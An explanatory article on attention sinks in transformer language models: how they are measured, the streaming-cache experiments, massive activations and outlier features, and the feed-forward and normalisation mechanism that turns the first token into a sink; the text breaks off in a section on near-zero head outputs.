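# Attention sinks in transformer language models: the over-mixing account and the outlier features behind them

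## What attention sinks are and how they are measured

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models, process text as tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and use attention to carry information from one token to another. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many later tokens, regardless of its meaning. In most models the sink is the first token of the text, often a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker with no content of its own.

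*From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token gets 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks in many kinds of transformers. It mostly treats them as a nuisance because they make attention harder to interpret and, it reports, make hallucinations worse.

Researchers disagree about why training produces attention sinks. One explanation is that sinks protect the model from blending tokens together too much, because attention weight that goes to an empty first token does no blending. Another is that sinks, especially those later in the text, collect a group of tokens and mark them with a shared signal that later layers can use. Both explanations depend on details of the transformer's arithmetic.

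### The parts of a decoder-only transformer

A decoder-only transformer, such as a GPT or Llama model, predicts each token from the tokens before it. It first uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is a few thousand in a mid-sized model. Each place in the vector is called a channel. The vectors then pass through $L$ layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

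Each block computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. This running sum is the token's residual stream. We write $x_i$ for the residual vector of token $i$ as it reaches an attention block. Because blocks only add to the stream, a very large value that one block writes into a channel stays there until a later block cancels it.

Before a block does its work, the model rescales a copy of the residual vector to a standard length. This is pre-normalisation, and nearly all large language models use it. In the Llama family the operation is, leaving aside a learned scale for each channel,

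$$\tilde{x}_i = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i \rVert}.$$

The residual stream keeps its original size, but the block receives only the direction of $x_i$. If one channel of $x_i$ is much larger than all the others, the block's input points almost entirely along that channel.

An attention block contains $H$ heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies $\tilde{x}_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key sets how much weight $i$ gives to $j$, and the value is what $j$ then contributes:

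$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)} \quad (j \le i), \qquad x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} v_j^{(h)}.$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of each query and key, $W_O^{(h)}$ is a learned matrix that maps head $h$'s output into the residual stream, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The formula leaves out positional encoding. Most current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before taking the dot product.

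The softmax in the first formula makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so a head must distribute a full unit of weight even when no earlier token is relevant to token $i$. Nearly every explanation of sinks starts from this constraint. The head can keep its output small only by putting the weight where the value vectors are small or cancel out.

The sums also stop at $i$ because the causal mask prevents a token from attending to later tokens. The first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, and it can attend only to itself, so $\alpha_{11} = 1$ always. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that its vector at every layer therefore depends on no other token in the text.

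### A sink in an attention matrix

The weights of one head on one text form a triangular matrix, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token that receives attention. The numbers in this example are made up.

| | BOS | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BOS** | 1.00 | | | | |
| **The** | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | |
| **cat** | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | |
| **sat** | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 | |
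| **down** | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Each row sums to one. The head may link verbs to their subjects, since "sat" gives 0.20 to "cat", but even in that row most of the weight goes to BOS. A heat map of the matrix would show a bright vertical stripe at the left edge, the usual visual sign of a sink. The first column averages 0.86, whereas "cat" averages just under 0.10 over the three tokens that can attend to it.

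A sink is thus a property of a whole column of the attention matrix. A single instance of one token attending strongly to another is ordinary attention. In trained models, the same column also tends to dominate in many heads at once, so researchers want a single number that summarizes sinks across the whole model.

### The sink rate

The standard number comes from Gu and colleagues. For each head, average the first column of the attention matrix over a text of $T$ tokens. Then count the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

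$$\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_{i1}^{(\ell,h)}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell,h)} > \epsilon\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a toy model has two layers of two heads, whose average attention to the first token is 0.25 and 0.34 in the first layer, and 0.55 and 0.86 in the second. The last is the head in the matrix above. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, three of the four heads exceed the threshold, so the sink rate is 75%. With $\epsilon = 0.8$, only one does, and the rate is 25%. The first token's share of all attention is the mean of the four averages, 50%. Readers of this literature can easily confuse "80% of heads" with "80% of attention".

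The toy example is too short for a threshold of 0.3 to identify sink heads reliably. In a text of five tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would average $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15)/5 \approx 0.46$ on the first token. The 0.34 head therefore counts as a sink head even though it favours the first token less than even spreading would. With 64 tokens, the even-spreading average drops to about 0.07, so a score above 0.3 begins to indicate a preference for the first token.

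Gu and colleagues settle on $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$, and they are frank that no principle singles out a best threshold. Averaging over 100 sequences, they find that the measured rate tends to fall as the test sequence gets longer, and that it falls more steeply for stricter thresholds. They picked 0.3 as strict enough to be informative without being too sensitive to length, and they hold $T$ fixed when they compare models. (The length in question is that of the test text. Whether *training* on longer texts strengthens sinks is a separate matter.)

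The choice of threshold can change the score substantially. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.3 by default but 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models, and reports 46% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Gu and colleagues, using 0.3, report 99% for the closely related Llama 3 8B. The prompts also differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but the two figures don't show a disagreement about the models.

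At the 0.3 setting, the rate is 97% for Mistral-7B, 92% for Llama-2-7B and 77% for GPT2-XL. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, barely changes the rate for the Llama models. Sinks appear even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. When Gu and colleagues fed the models strings of random tokens, the rates stayed high, between 70% and 91%. This fairly directly supports the "whatever its meaning" part of the definition, because the first token of a random string has no special role in a sentence.

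The first-token sink rate drops to zero in the Mistral and Llama models when the text is a single token repeated 64 times. Gu and colleagues prove that with the positional encodings these models use, identical tokens end up with identical residual vectors, so nothing distinguishes the first copy and the attention disperses. GPT2-XL still has a sink rate of 62%, presumably because GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, which keeps the copies from becoming identical.

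The sink rate covers only the first position unless it is computed for another column, so a low value does not prove that a model has no sinks. When Gu and colleagues trained a small model on texts whose first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second position, where 14% of heads had one, compared with 2% at the first. The rate also doesn't take value vectors into account. Two heads with identical attention weights can have very different effects on the residual stream, depending on whether the sink's value vector is close to zero, and much of the argument about what sinks do concerns that difference.

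### From "null attention" to the streaming experiment

Researchers noticed attention sinks several years before the pattern had that name. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), Vig and Belinkov examined GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. They called this "null attention" and filtered it out because they were studying syntax. They guessed that tokens attend to the first position by default when nothing elsewhere is relevant.

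The same month, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) reported a similar pattern in BERT, which has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to [SEP], a marker that separates and ends passages. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in 128 would get about 1/64 of it.

Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against the idea that [SEP] gathers information about its whole passage for other heads to pick up, since heads at the [SEP] position should then attend broadly over the passage. They also computed how much the model's loss would change with a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, small changes in that attention would barely affect the loss.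 They tentatively concluded that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, for heads whose specialty does not apply to the current token. For instance, in one head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words that are not nouns attend to [SEP].

The term "attention sink" dates from 2023 and came from attempts to limit the cache that a language model uses when generating text. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them, and it grows without limit as a conversation continues. Keeping only the most recent tokens would cap its size, but *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that the model fails badly as soon as the first tokens are discarded.

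They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among (lower is better). With a cache of only the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with linebreaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their position matters far more than their content, though content has a small effect.

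Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on other models with a longer text, holding the total cache size fixed and varying how many initial tokens it kept.

| Perplexity | none kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept | 8 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
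| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Llama-2-7B collapses without its first tokens, while Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B only get worse. Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four initial tokens, but only Llama-2-7B needs that many, and one is enough for the other three models. Their explanation is that training texts for models that need several usually begin at an arbitrary point in a document, so no single token consistently comes first and the sink spreads over several tokens.

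Xiao and colleagues attribute the damage from losing an uninformative token to the change in the softmax denominator. In the last row of the made-up matrix, BOS holds 0.85 of the weight and the other four tokens share 0.15. If BOS is removed, the softmax multiplies the remaining weights by nearly seven, to 0.20, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.13. A head that was adding very little from those tokens now adds them at full strength, and the same thing happens in most heads of most layers. This also reconciles the damage with the tiny gradients that Clark and colleagues measured in BERT, since a slight shift of weight towards or away from the sink can be harmless even when removing the sink is very harmful.

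The experiment shows that trained models depend on sinks. A network can depend on a feature that arose by accident, though, so the collapse doesn't show whether sinks are useful beyond giving the softmax somewhere to put its weight. The finding soon had practical uses. Xiao and colleagues ran several models stably over 4 million tokens by keeping the first tokens permanently, and in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, open-weight models with a learned term in each head's softmax that serves the same purpose as a sink.

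The term "attention sink" comes from graph theory, according to *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, MIT HAN Lab's retrospective on the discovery. A sink in a directed graph is a node that receives flow and passes none on. The name implies that an attention sink also passes nothing on, which is now disputed.

### Sinks, massive activations and outlier features

Attention sinks occur alongside very large values inside the model, and people often conflate the two. An attention sink is a pattern in the attention weights, while massive activations and outlier features appear in the residual stream or other internal vectors. Massive activations and outlier features differ in which tokens they affect.

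A massive activation is a single extreme number: one channel of one token's residual vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, propose as a loose definition that its magnitude should exceed 100 and be around 1,000 times the median of its layer or more. In Llama-2-7B the largest reaches 2,622, where the median is 0.2. Such values are extremely rare. On a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 numbers in the layer qualify, always in channels 1415 and 2533, and always at the first token or at the first full stop or linebreak. In Llama-2-13B they occur at the first token only. (That is lucky for the linebreak test, which Xiao and colleagues ran on the 13B model. In the 7B model a linebreak would have been a poor choice of neutral filler.)

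An outlier feature is a channel whose values are unusually large across many tokens. The usual criteria come from *LLM.int8()* (2022), which studies running models in 8-bit arithmetic, where a few large values make the rounding of all the others less accurate. A channel qualifies if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. In the larger models of that study, outliers affected about 75% of positions, whereas massive activations in a typical model occur at only one or two tokens.

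Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier features and massive activations occur in the same channels. Using nearly the same criteria, they found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of them in a channel that carries massive activations. The two are therefore distinct in these models, but the number of outlier features depends heavily on the cut-off. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) reports that the same criteria identify no outlier channels in its own 6-billion-parameter models, and that most of its model variants still had none at a lower threshold of 4.2. The term "outlier" is also used loosely. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to both massive activations and what it calls channel-wise outliers, so a claim that "outliers cause sinks" may be about either.

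Sinks and massive activations tend to fall on the same tokens, but the two can be separated. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with altered normalisation and found that massive activations shrank drastically while sinks remained.

How does a token with no content acquire a key that nearly every later query matches? Part of the answer lies in how massive activations arise. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single channel at the input of one feed-forward block. It is harder to say what function sinks serve, if any. Training produces them in models of almost every size, though no one designs the models to have them. That could mean they do something useful for the model, or merely that softmax attention makes them hard to avoid.

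## How outlier activations turn a token into a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, in which Sun and colleagues examined seven Llama and Qwen models, gives the fullest account of how a token with no content gets a key that nearly every later query matches. (The 2024 paper that named massive activations is by a different Sun.) An early feed-forward block writes very large values into a few channels of the first token's residual vector. Normalisation then turns that vector into nearly the same input for every later attention block, so the token's key hardly varies from text to text, and many heads have queries that match it.

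### The life cycle of a spike

Sun and colleagues tracked the three largest channels of the residual stream from layer to layer. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B make 64 blocks. The first token's values are ordinary until block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds extreme values to a few channels. They call block 4 a step-up block. Later blocks typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those channels, so the extreme values remain. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the channels to their normal range.

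The other models follow the same pattern with different block numbers. In Qwen3 8B, the step-up block is number 14 of 72, and blocks 70 and 72 together cancel the spike. The end of the cycle is less well understood than the beginning. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found massive activations at the first token again in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B. They may have seen the cancellation, since cancelling a spike, like creating one, takes an enormous output, but they do not identify the cause.

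### Why it happens to the first token

Because the first token attends only to itself, the attention block's whole output for that token is, with $W_V^{(h)}$ as the matrix that produces head $h$'s values,

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} v_1^{(h)} = \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\Big)\tilde{x}_1 = M\tilde{x}_1 .$$

The matrix $M$ is the same for every text. According to Sun and colleagues, it consistently pushes the first token's vector towards one direction, the trigger direction, which the step-up block then amplifies.

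A fixed linear map doesn't fully explain why the first token differs, though, because the same value and output matrices act on every token. At later positions, each head first blends several value vectors, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) base their explanation on this blending in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. An average of many unrelated vectors lies close to their common mean, and only the first token is not averaged with others. They fed Llama-2-7B random tokens and measured how much the first layer's blended values varied from text to text. The variation was much higher at the first position than anywhere else and dropped sharply just after it.

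They then created sinks at other positions. When they blocked the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, it immediately became a sink, although its position had not changed. In a second experiment, they left the mask alone and increased the difference between the token's blended output $o$ and the mean output $\mu$ by replacing $o$ with $\mu + \lambda(o - \mu)$. Raising $\lambda$ also produced a sink, but multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not.

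Li and colleagues take the failed control as evidence that variance matters and length does not, but it may be better evidence that direction matters. Since $\lambda o = \mu + \lambda(o-\mu) + (\lambda - 1)\mu$, the control scales the deviation from the mean by the same factor as the successful version and differs only by adding a multiple of the mean. With that term added, the output keeps its original direction, and no sink forms. One would expect this result if the step-up block responds to a particular direction.

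Nearly every token spikes when it comes first. Sun and colleagues put every item of each model's vocabulary at position one and counted how many spiked. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did. The share was 98.40% in the two Qwen2.5 models and above 99.6% in the other five. The same items rarely spiked at later positions. Most of those that didn't spike at position one were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their starting values.

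That is strong evidence that the sink depends on position rather than meaning in those seven models, but training can tie the sink to one token. Barbero and colleagues trained a model on texts that always began with BOS. When they left BOS out at test time, the model's sink rate fell from 90.84% to 0.05% and its validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without BOS had a sink rate of about 65% with or without it. Presumably, if BOS always comes first in training, the model doesn't need a trigger that works for other tokens and so doesn't learn one.

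A token that attends to other tokens can also become a sink. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) covers small two-layer attention networks without positional encodings. With a causal mask, sinks formed on the first token. With a prefix mask, which lets the first few tokens attend to one another in both directions, sinks formed on all of those tokens.

### Full stops and linebreaks

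Full stops and linebreaks can spike in the middle of a text, where they have plenty of earlier tokens to attend to. Sun and colleagues trace this to the learned scale factors that RMSNorm, Llama's normalisation, applies to each channel. The embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the vector of scale factors, so they come out of the early normalisations unusually long. In several early heads, the token then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before it. Like the first token, it is blended little with other tokens and goes through a nearly fixed linear map, and its output lines up with the trigger direction.

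This doesn't explain why, in Llama-2-7B, only the *first* full stop or linebreak spikes. A second full stop may divide its attention between itself and the first because their keys draw equal attention, which would bring back the blending. Sun and colleagues don't test this.

### The quadratic amplifier

Llama-style feed-forward blocks use a design called SwiGLU. Each hidden neuron $i$ takes two dot products with the normalised input $\tilde{x}$, one with a gate vector $g_i$ and one with an "up" vector $u_i$. It passes the first through a function called SiLU, multiplies the results and writes the product into the residual stream along a fixed column of weights. If $D_{ki}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to channel $k$, the output in channel $k$ is

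$$F_k(\tilde{x}) = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot\tilde{x})\,(u_i\cdot\tilde{x}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero: $\mathrm{SiLU}(5)\approx 4.97$ and $\mathrm{SiLU}(-5)\approx -0.03$. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that it changes the gate values of spike tokens very little, so they replace $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$. The output is then a product of two linear functions of the input, summed over neurons:

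$$F_k(\tilde{x}) \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde{x})(u_i\cdot\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x}^\top U_k\,\tilde{x}, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top .$$

A number equals its own transpose, so $\tilde{x}^\top U_k\tilde{x} = \tilde{x}^\top U_k^\top\tilde{x}$, and only the symmetric part $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$ matters. A symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that says how strongly the matrix responds along it. For most channels no eigenvalue stands out. For the spike channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than the rest, so $S_k \approx \lambda_k ss^\top$ for some unit vector $s$, which is the trigger direction. Normalisation has given $\tilde{x}$ the length $\sqrt{d}$. Writing $\theta$ for the angle between $\tilde{x}$ and $s$,

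$$F_k(\tilde{x}) \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde{x})^2 = \lambda_k\left(\sqrt{d}\cos\theta\right)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta .$$

Sun and colleagues print the last expression as $\lambda_k\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, omitting the square that follows from their previous line. This doesn't affect their argument, but it changes the size of the effect. With $d = 4096$, a vector pointing in a random direction has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of $1/4096$ and gets an output of about $\lambda_k$. A vector with $\cos\theta = 0.5$ gets $1024\,\lambda_k$, whereas the printed formula gives only $32\,\lambda_k$.

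The formula also explains why few channels spike and why they spike together. Few channels have a large $\lambda_k$, and those that do share nearly the same $s$. The ratio between spike channels $k$ and $m$ is therefore $\lambda_k/\lambda_m$, whichever token triggers them. In Llama-2-7B, the matrices $U_k$ with exceptionally large entries belong to the spike channels and occur only in the step-up and step-down blocks.

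Replacing $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ by $z$ assumes that SiLU leaves the gate values nearly unchanged, and only Llama-2-7B comes close to meeting this assumption among the six models Mao and colleagues tested. They compared the gate values of first tokens before and after SiLU. If SiLU did nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. They are 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama-2-7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B.

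Mao and colleagues derive quadratic growth without it. Let one input channel $m$ have the value $c$ and hold the others fixed. As $c$ grows, each neuron's gate value approaches $c\,g_{im}$ if the weight $g_{im}$ is positive and zero if it is negative, while its other factor grows like $c\,u_{im}$. The block's output therefore approaches

$$F(\tilde{x}) = c^2\sum_i \max(g_{im},0)\,u_{im}\,D_{:i} + o(c^2),$$

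where $D_{:i}$ is the column that neuron $i$ writes and $o(c^2)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $c^2$. SiLU may silence thousands of neurons and the quadratic term will survive, provided the neurons that write the spike stay on. This may be why the spikes look so alike across models that fail the original assumption. For models whose trigger works through negative values of $c$, the signs reverse.

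In Llama 3.2 1B, a single term makes up almost all of the sum. For a typical first token, channel 894 of the step-up block's input is 8.8, and every other channel is below 2 in absolute value. Neuron 1417, one of 8,192 in the block, accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients for channel 894, and the column it writes is concentrated in a few channels. The spike is essentially a magnified copy of that column. When Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest entry was moved into channel 894, but not if it was moved into channel 0 or channel 1742.

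In Llama-2-7B, the same method identifies neurons 10411 and 7890. Li and colleagues had independently singled out neuron 7890 because its weights are unusually large. They found that it feeds channel 2533, one of the two channels where the 2024 study located the model's massive activations.

### From spike to key

Normalisation passes on only a vector's direction, so attention blocks never receive the spike at its full size. Without the learned scale, no normalised value can exceed $\sqrt{d}$. Here are two invented tokens with eight channels each, both with spikes in channels 3 and 6.

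| Channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | −2 | 800 | 0.5 | 1 | −600 | 2 | −1 |
| Token B | −2 | 1 | 840 | 1 | −1 | −630 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A, normalised | 0.00 | −0.01 | 2.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.70 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B, normalised | −0.01 | 0.00 | 2.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.70 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

On the six ordinary channels alone, A and B point in different directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.49. With the spike channels included, their similarity is 0.99998. Normalisation removes nearly all the differences between them and leaves only the ratio between the spike channels, which the amplifier keeps fixed. Sun and colleagues found the same in Llama-2-7B, where spike tokens differ before the step-up block but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it. They compare the resulting vector to a model parameter because it hardly depends on the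 text.

With only two channels active, a head's key for such a token is a combination of just two vectors of weights. Suppose that the head has two-dimensional keys, that channel 3 contributes $(2, 0)$ per unit and that channel 6 contributes $(0, -2)$. Tokens A and B then both get the key

$$k = 2.26\,(2,0) - 1.70\,(0,-2) \approx (4.53,\ 3.39).$$

If a later token's query is $(2, 1)$, its score for this key is $(2\times4.53 + 3.39)/\sqrt{2} \approx 8.8$. A sink whose score exceeds those of $n$ equal competitors by $g$ gets a share $e^{g}/(e^{g}+n)$ of the attention. If the ordinary keys score about zero, then $g \approx 8.8$, and the sink gets about 98% of the attention against 100 competitors and 87% against 1,000. The share shrinks as the text grows even though the gap stays the same, which may partly explain why measured sink rates fall on longer test texts.

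A head whose queries lay near $(3, -4)$ would give the same key a score of zero and have no sink. This example ignores positional rotation, which changes the angle between query and key with distance. Sun and colleagues separate sink heads from the others in roughly this way. The sink's key is always available, and a head becomes a sink head if its usual queries lie closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In real models, the sink keys are easy to set apart because they typically span only one or two of a head's dimensions, of which there are 128 in Llama-2-7B. The sink's value vector also becomes nearly constant, and in many sink heads it is small.

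### Switching the spike off

If spikes cause sinks in this way, removing the trigger should remove the sink. Mao and colleagues tested this on ten ordinary sentences in Llama 3.2 1B. They overwrote channel 894 of the first token at the input to the step-up block, changed nothing else, and measured how much attention the first token received in the next layer.

The first token got 0.89 of the attention with the channel at its usual value of 8.81, and about the same at every setting down to −2.5. Below that, its share dropped steeply, settling at about 0.46 once the channel reached −7.5. The massive activations were present with the channel at +25 and absent at −25.

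Mao and colleagues conclude that the channel controls the sink. Making its value negative enough does weaken the sink, and the flat upper stretch fits the normalisation argument, because once a spike dominates the vector, a bigger one barely changes its direction. But the flat stretch includes zero. In the random strings they also examined, later tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in this channel and did not spike, yet the first token stays a full sink when its channel is set to the same range. Something else about the first token must be enough to sustain the sink, perhaps its other channels acting on the same neuron. A strongly negative value would then weaken the sink by closing that neuron's gate. The remaining 0.46 is also hard to interpret without the sentence lengths, since spreading attention evenly over ten tokens would already give the first one 0.29.

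Shi and colleagues removed whole components, mainly from Qwen3-4B. In that model, spikes emerge in layer 7 for inputs from about ten tokens to more than a thousand, and on tasks from mathematics to open-ended text. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block enlarges the first token far more than the others, because the first token's values are concentrated in channels with large learned scales. The feed-forward block then amplifies the difference.

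Removing the normalisation left a smaller spike throughout the network. When the feed-forward block was removed, a spike still emerged in the middle layers but faded with depth. These results don't fit the paper's title well. The layer seems necessary for a full-size, lasting spike, but other parts of the network can produce a weaker one without it.

Shi and colleagues find a layer of this kind in all ten models they list, and its position matches Sun and colleagues' results for the Qwen models that both groups cover. They place it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, while Mao and colleagues place the step-up block in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and Mao's groups use different criteria. Shi and colleagues also note that first-token norms in Llama 3.1 keep rising after the layer they pick, so the spike may start less abruptly there than in Qwen.

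They also tested how much the trained model relies on the spike. Zeroing the largest channels of the first token's vector cut accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing. Zeroing random channels cut it nearly as much, to 56.0%, so the damage is not specific to the spike. A gentler mask, on the tenth of channels with the largest normalisation scales, weakened the sink and slightly raised the average over five benchmarks, from 64.4% to 64.9%.

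The order in which activation spikes and sinks appear is another check on whether spikes cause sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares the layer where first-token activations jump most with the layer where attention to the first token jumps most. The activation jump comes two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. It never comes after the attention jump, which is consistent with spikes causing sinks. The paper also reports holding the three largest spike channels at zero or at their median throughout each model. The effect on attention differed between models, and the paper concludes that the causal link depends on the architecture.

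The explanation above covers a single pass through a trained model. During training, sinks may instead lead to massive activations, because a token that receives attention from many later tokens also receives gradients from all of them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a test in which weakening those gradients suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place.

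### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 differs from Llama in two ways that matter here: it has learned position vectors, written $p_j$ for position $j$, and its queries and keys include learned constants, or biases. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the 124-million-parameter version to these parts. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, the score before scaling is

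$$(W_Q\tilde{x}_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_K\tilde{x}_j + b_K) = (W_Q\tilde{x}_i)\cdot(W_K\tilde{x}_j) + b_Q\cdot(W_K\tilde{x}_j) + (W_Q\tilde{x}_i + b_Q)\cdot b_K .$$

The last term is the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels it. The middle term depends only on the token receiving attention. If it is large for $j = 1$, every later token attends more to the first position, whatever the later token's query contains.

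It is large because the first layer's feed-forward block turns the position vector $p_1$ into one with extreme values in channels 138, 378 and 447, the channels that the key matrix and the query bias together weight most heavily. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part on 300 passages of 40 tokens, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of a passage to the first position.

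| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first position | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Erase the first token's embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
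| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights for the three spike channels | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 | 100% |

Replacing the first position vector or swapping the processed signals removes the sink almost completely, judged against the share of about 0.034 that the first position would receive if attention were spread evenly. The query bias and the three key channels account for only part of the sink, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other contributors remain. Erasing the token's embedding has almost no effect, which shows that the token's identity doesn't matter in this model.

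Gu and colleagues swapped the first position vector with another in GPT2-XL and saw the sink move with it. This is compatible with what Ran-Milo and colleagues found when they swapped raw position vectors, because the two swaps came at different stages. Gu and colleagues made theirs at the input, before the first feed-forward block processed the vectors, while Ran-Milo and colleagues made theirs in that block's output, after the conversion into spikes.

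No part of this circuit is universal. Llama models have no query bias, and other groups have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in transformers without positional encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures build sinks through different circuits, and that a fix aimed at one circuit may fail elsewhere because training can produce a different one. They infer this from the fact that sinks still form when individual components are absent, and did not trace the replacement circuits. The circuits in GPT-2 and Llama are still broadly similar. In both, an early feed-forward block produces spikes in a few channels at the first position, and the key matrices turn those channels into a high score.

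That shared pattern does not hold in every model. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sink tokens no longer reliably have the largest activations in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute.

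## How a sink lets an attention head do almost nothing

Softmax weights always sum to one, but a head's output can still be close to zero if nearly all of its attention goes to a token with a tiny value vector. The values in this made-up example have two dimensions.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.95 | (0.10, −0.05) | (0.095, −0.048) |
| A | 0.02 | (2, 1) | (0.040, 0.020) |
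| B | 0.02 | (−1, 2) | (−0.020, 0.040) |
| C | 0.01 | (1, −3) | (0.010, −0.030) |
| **Output** | | | **(0.125, −0.018)** |

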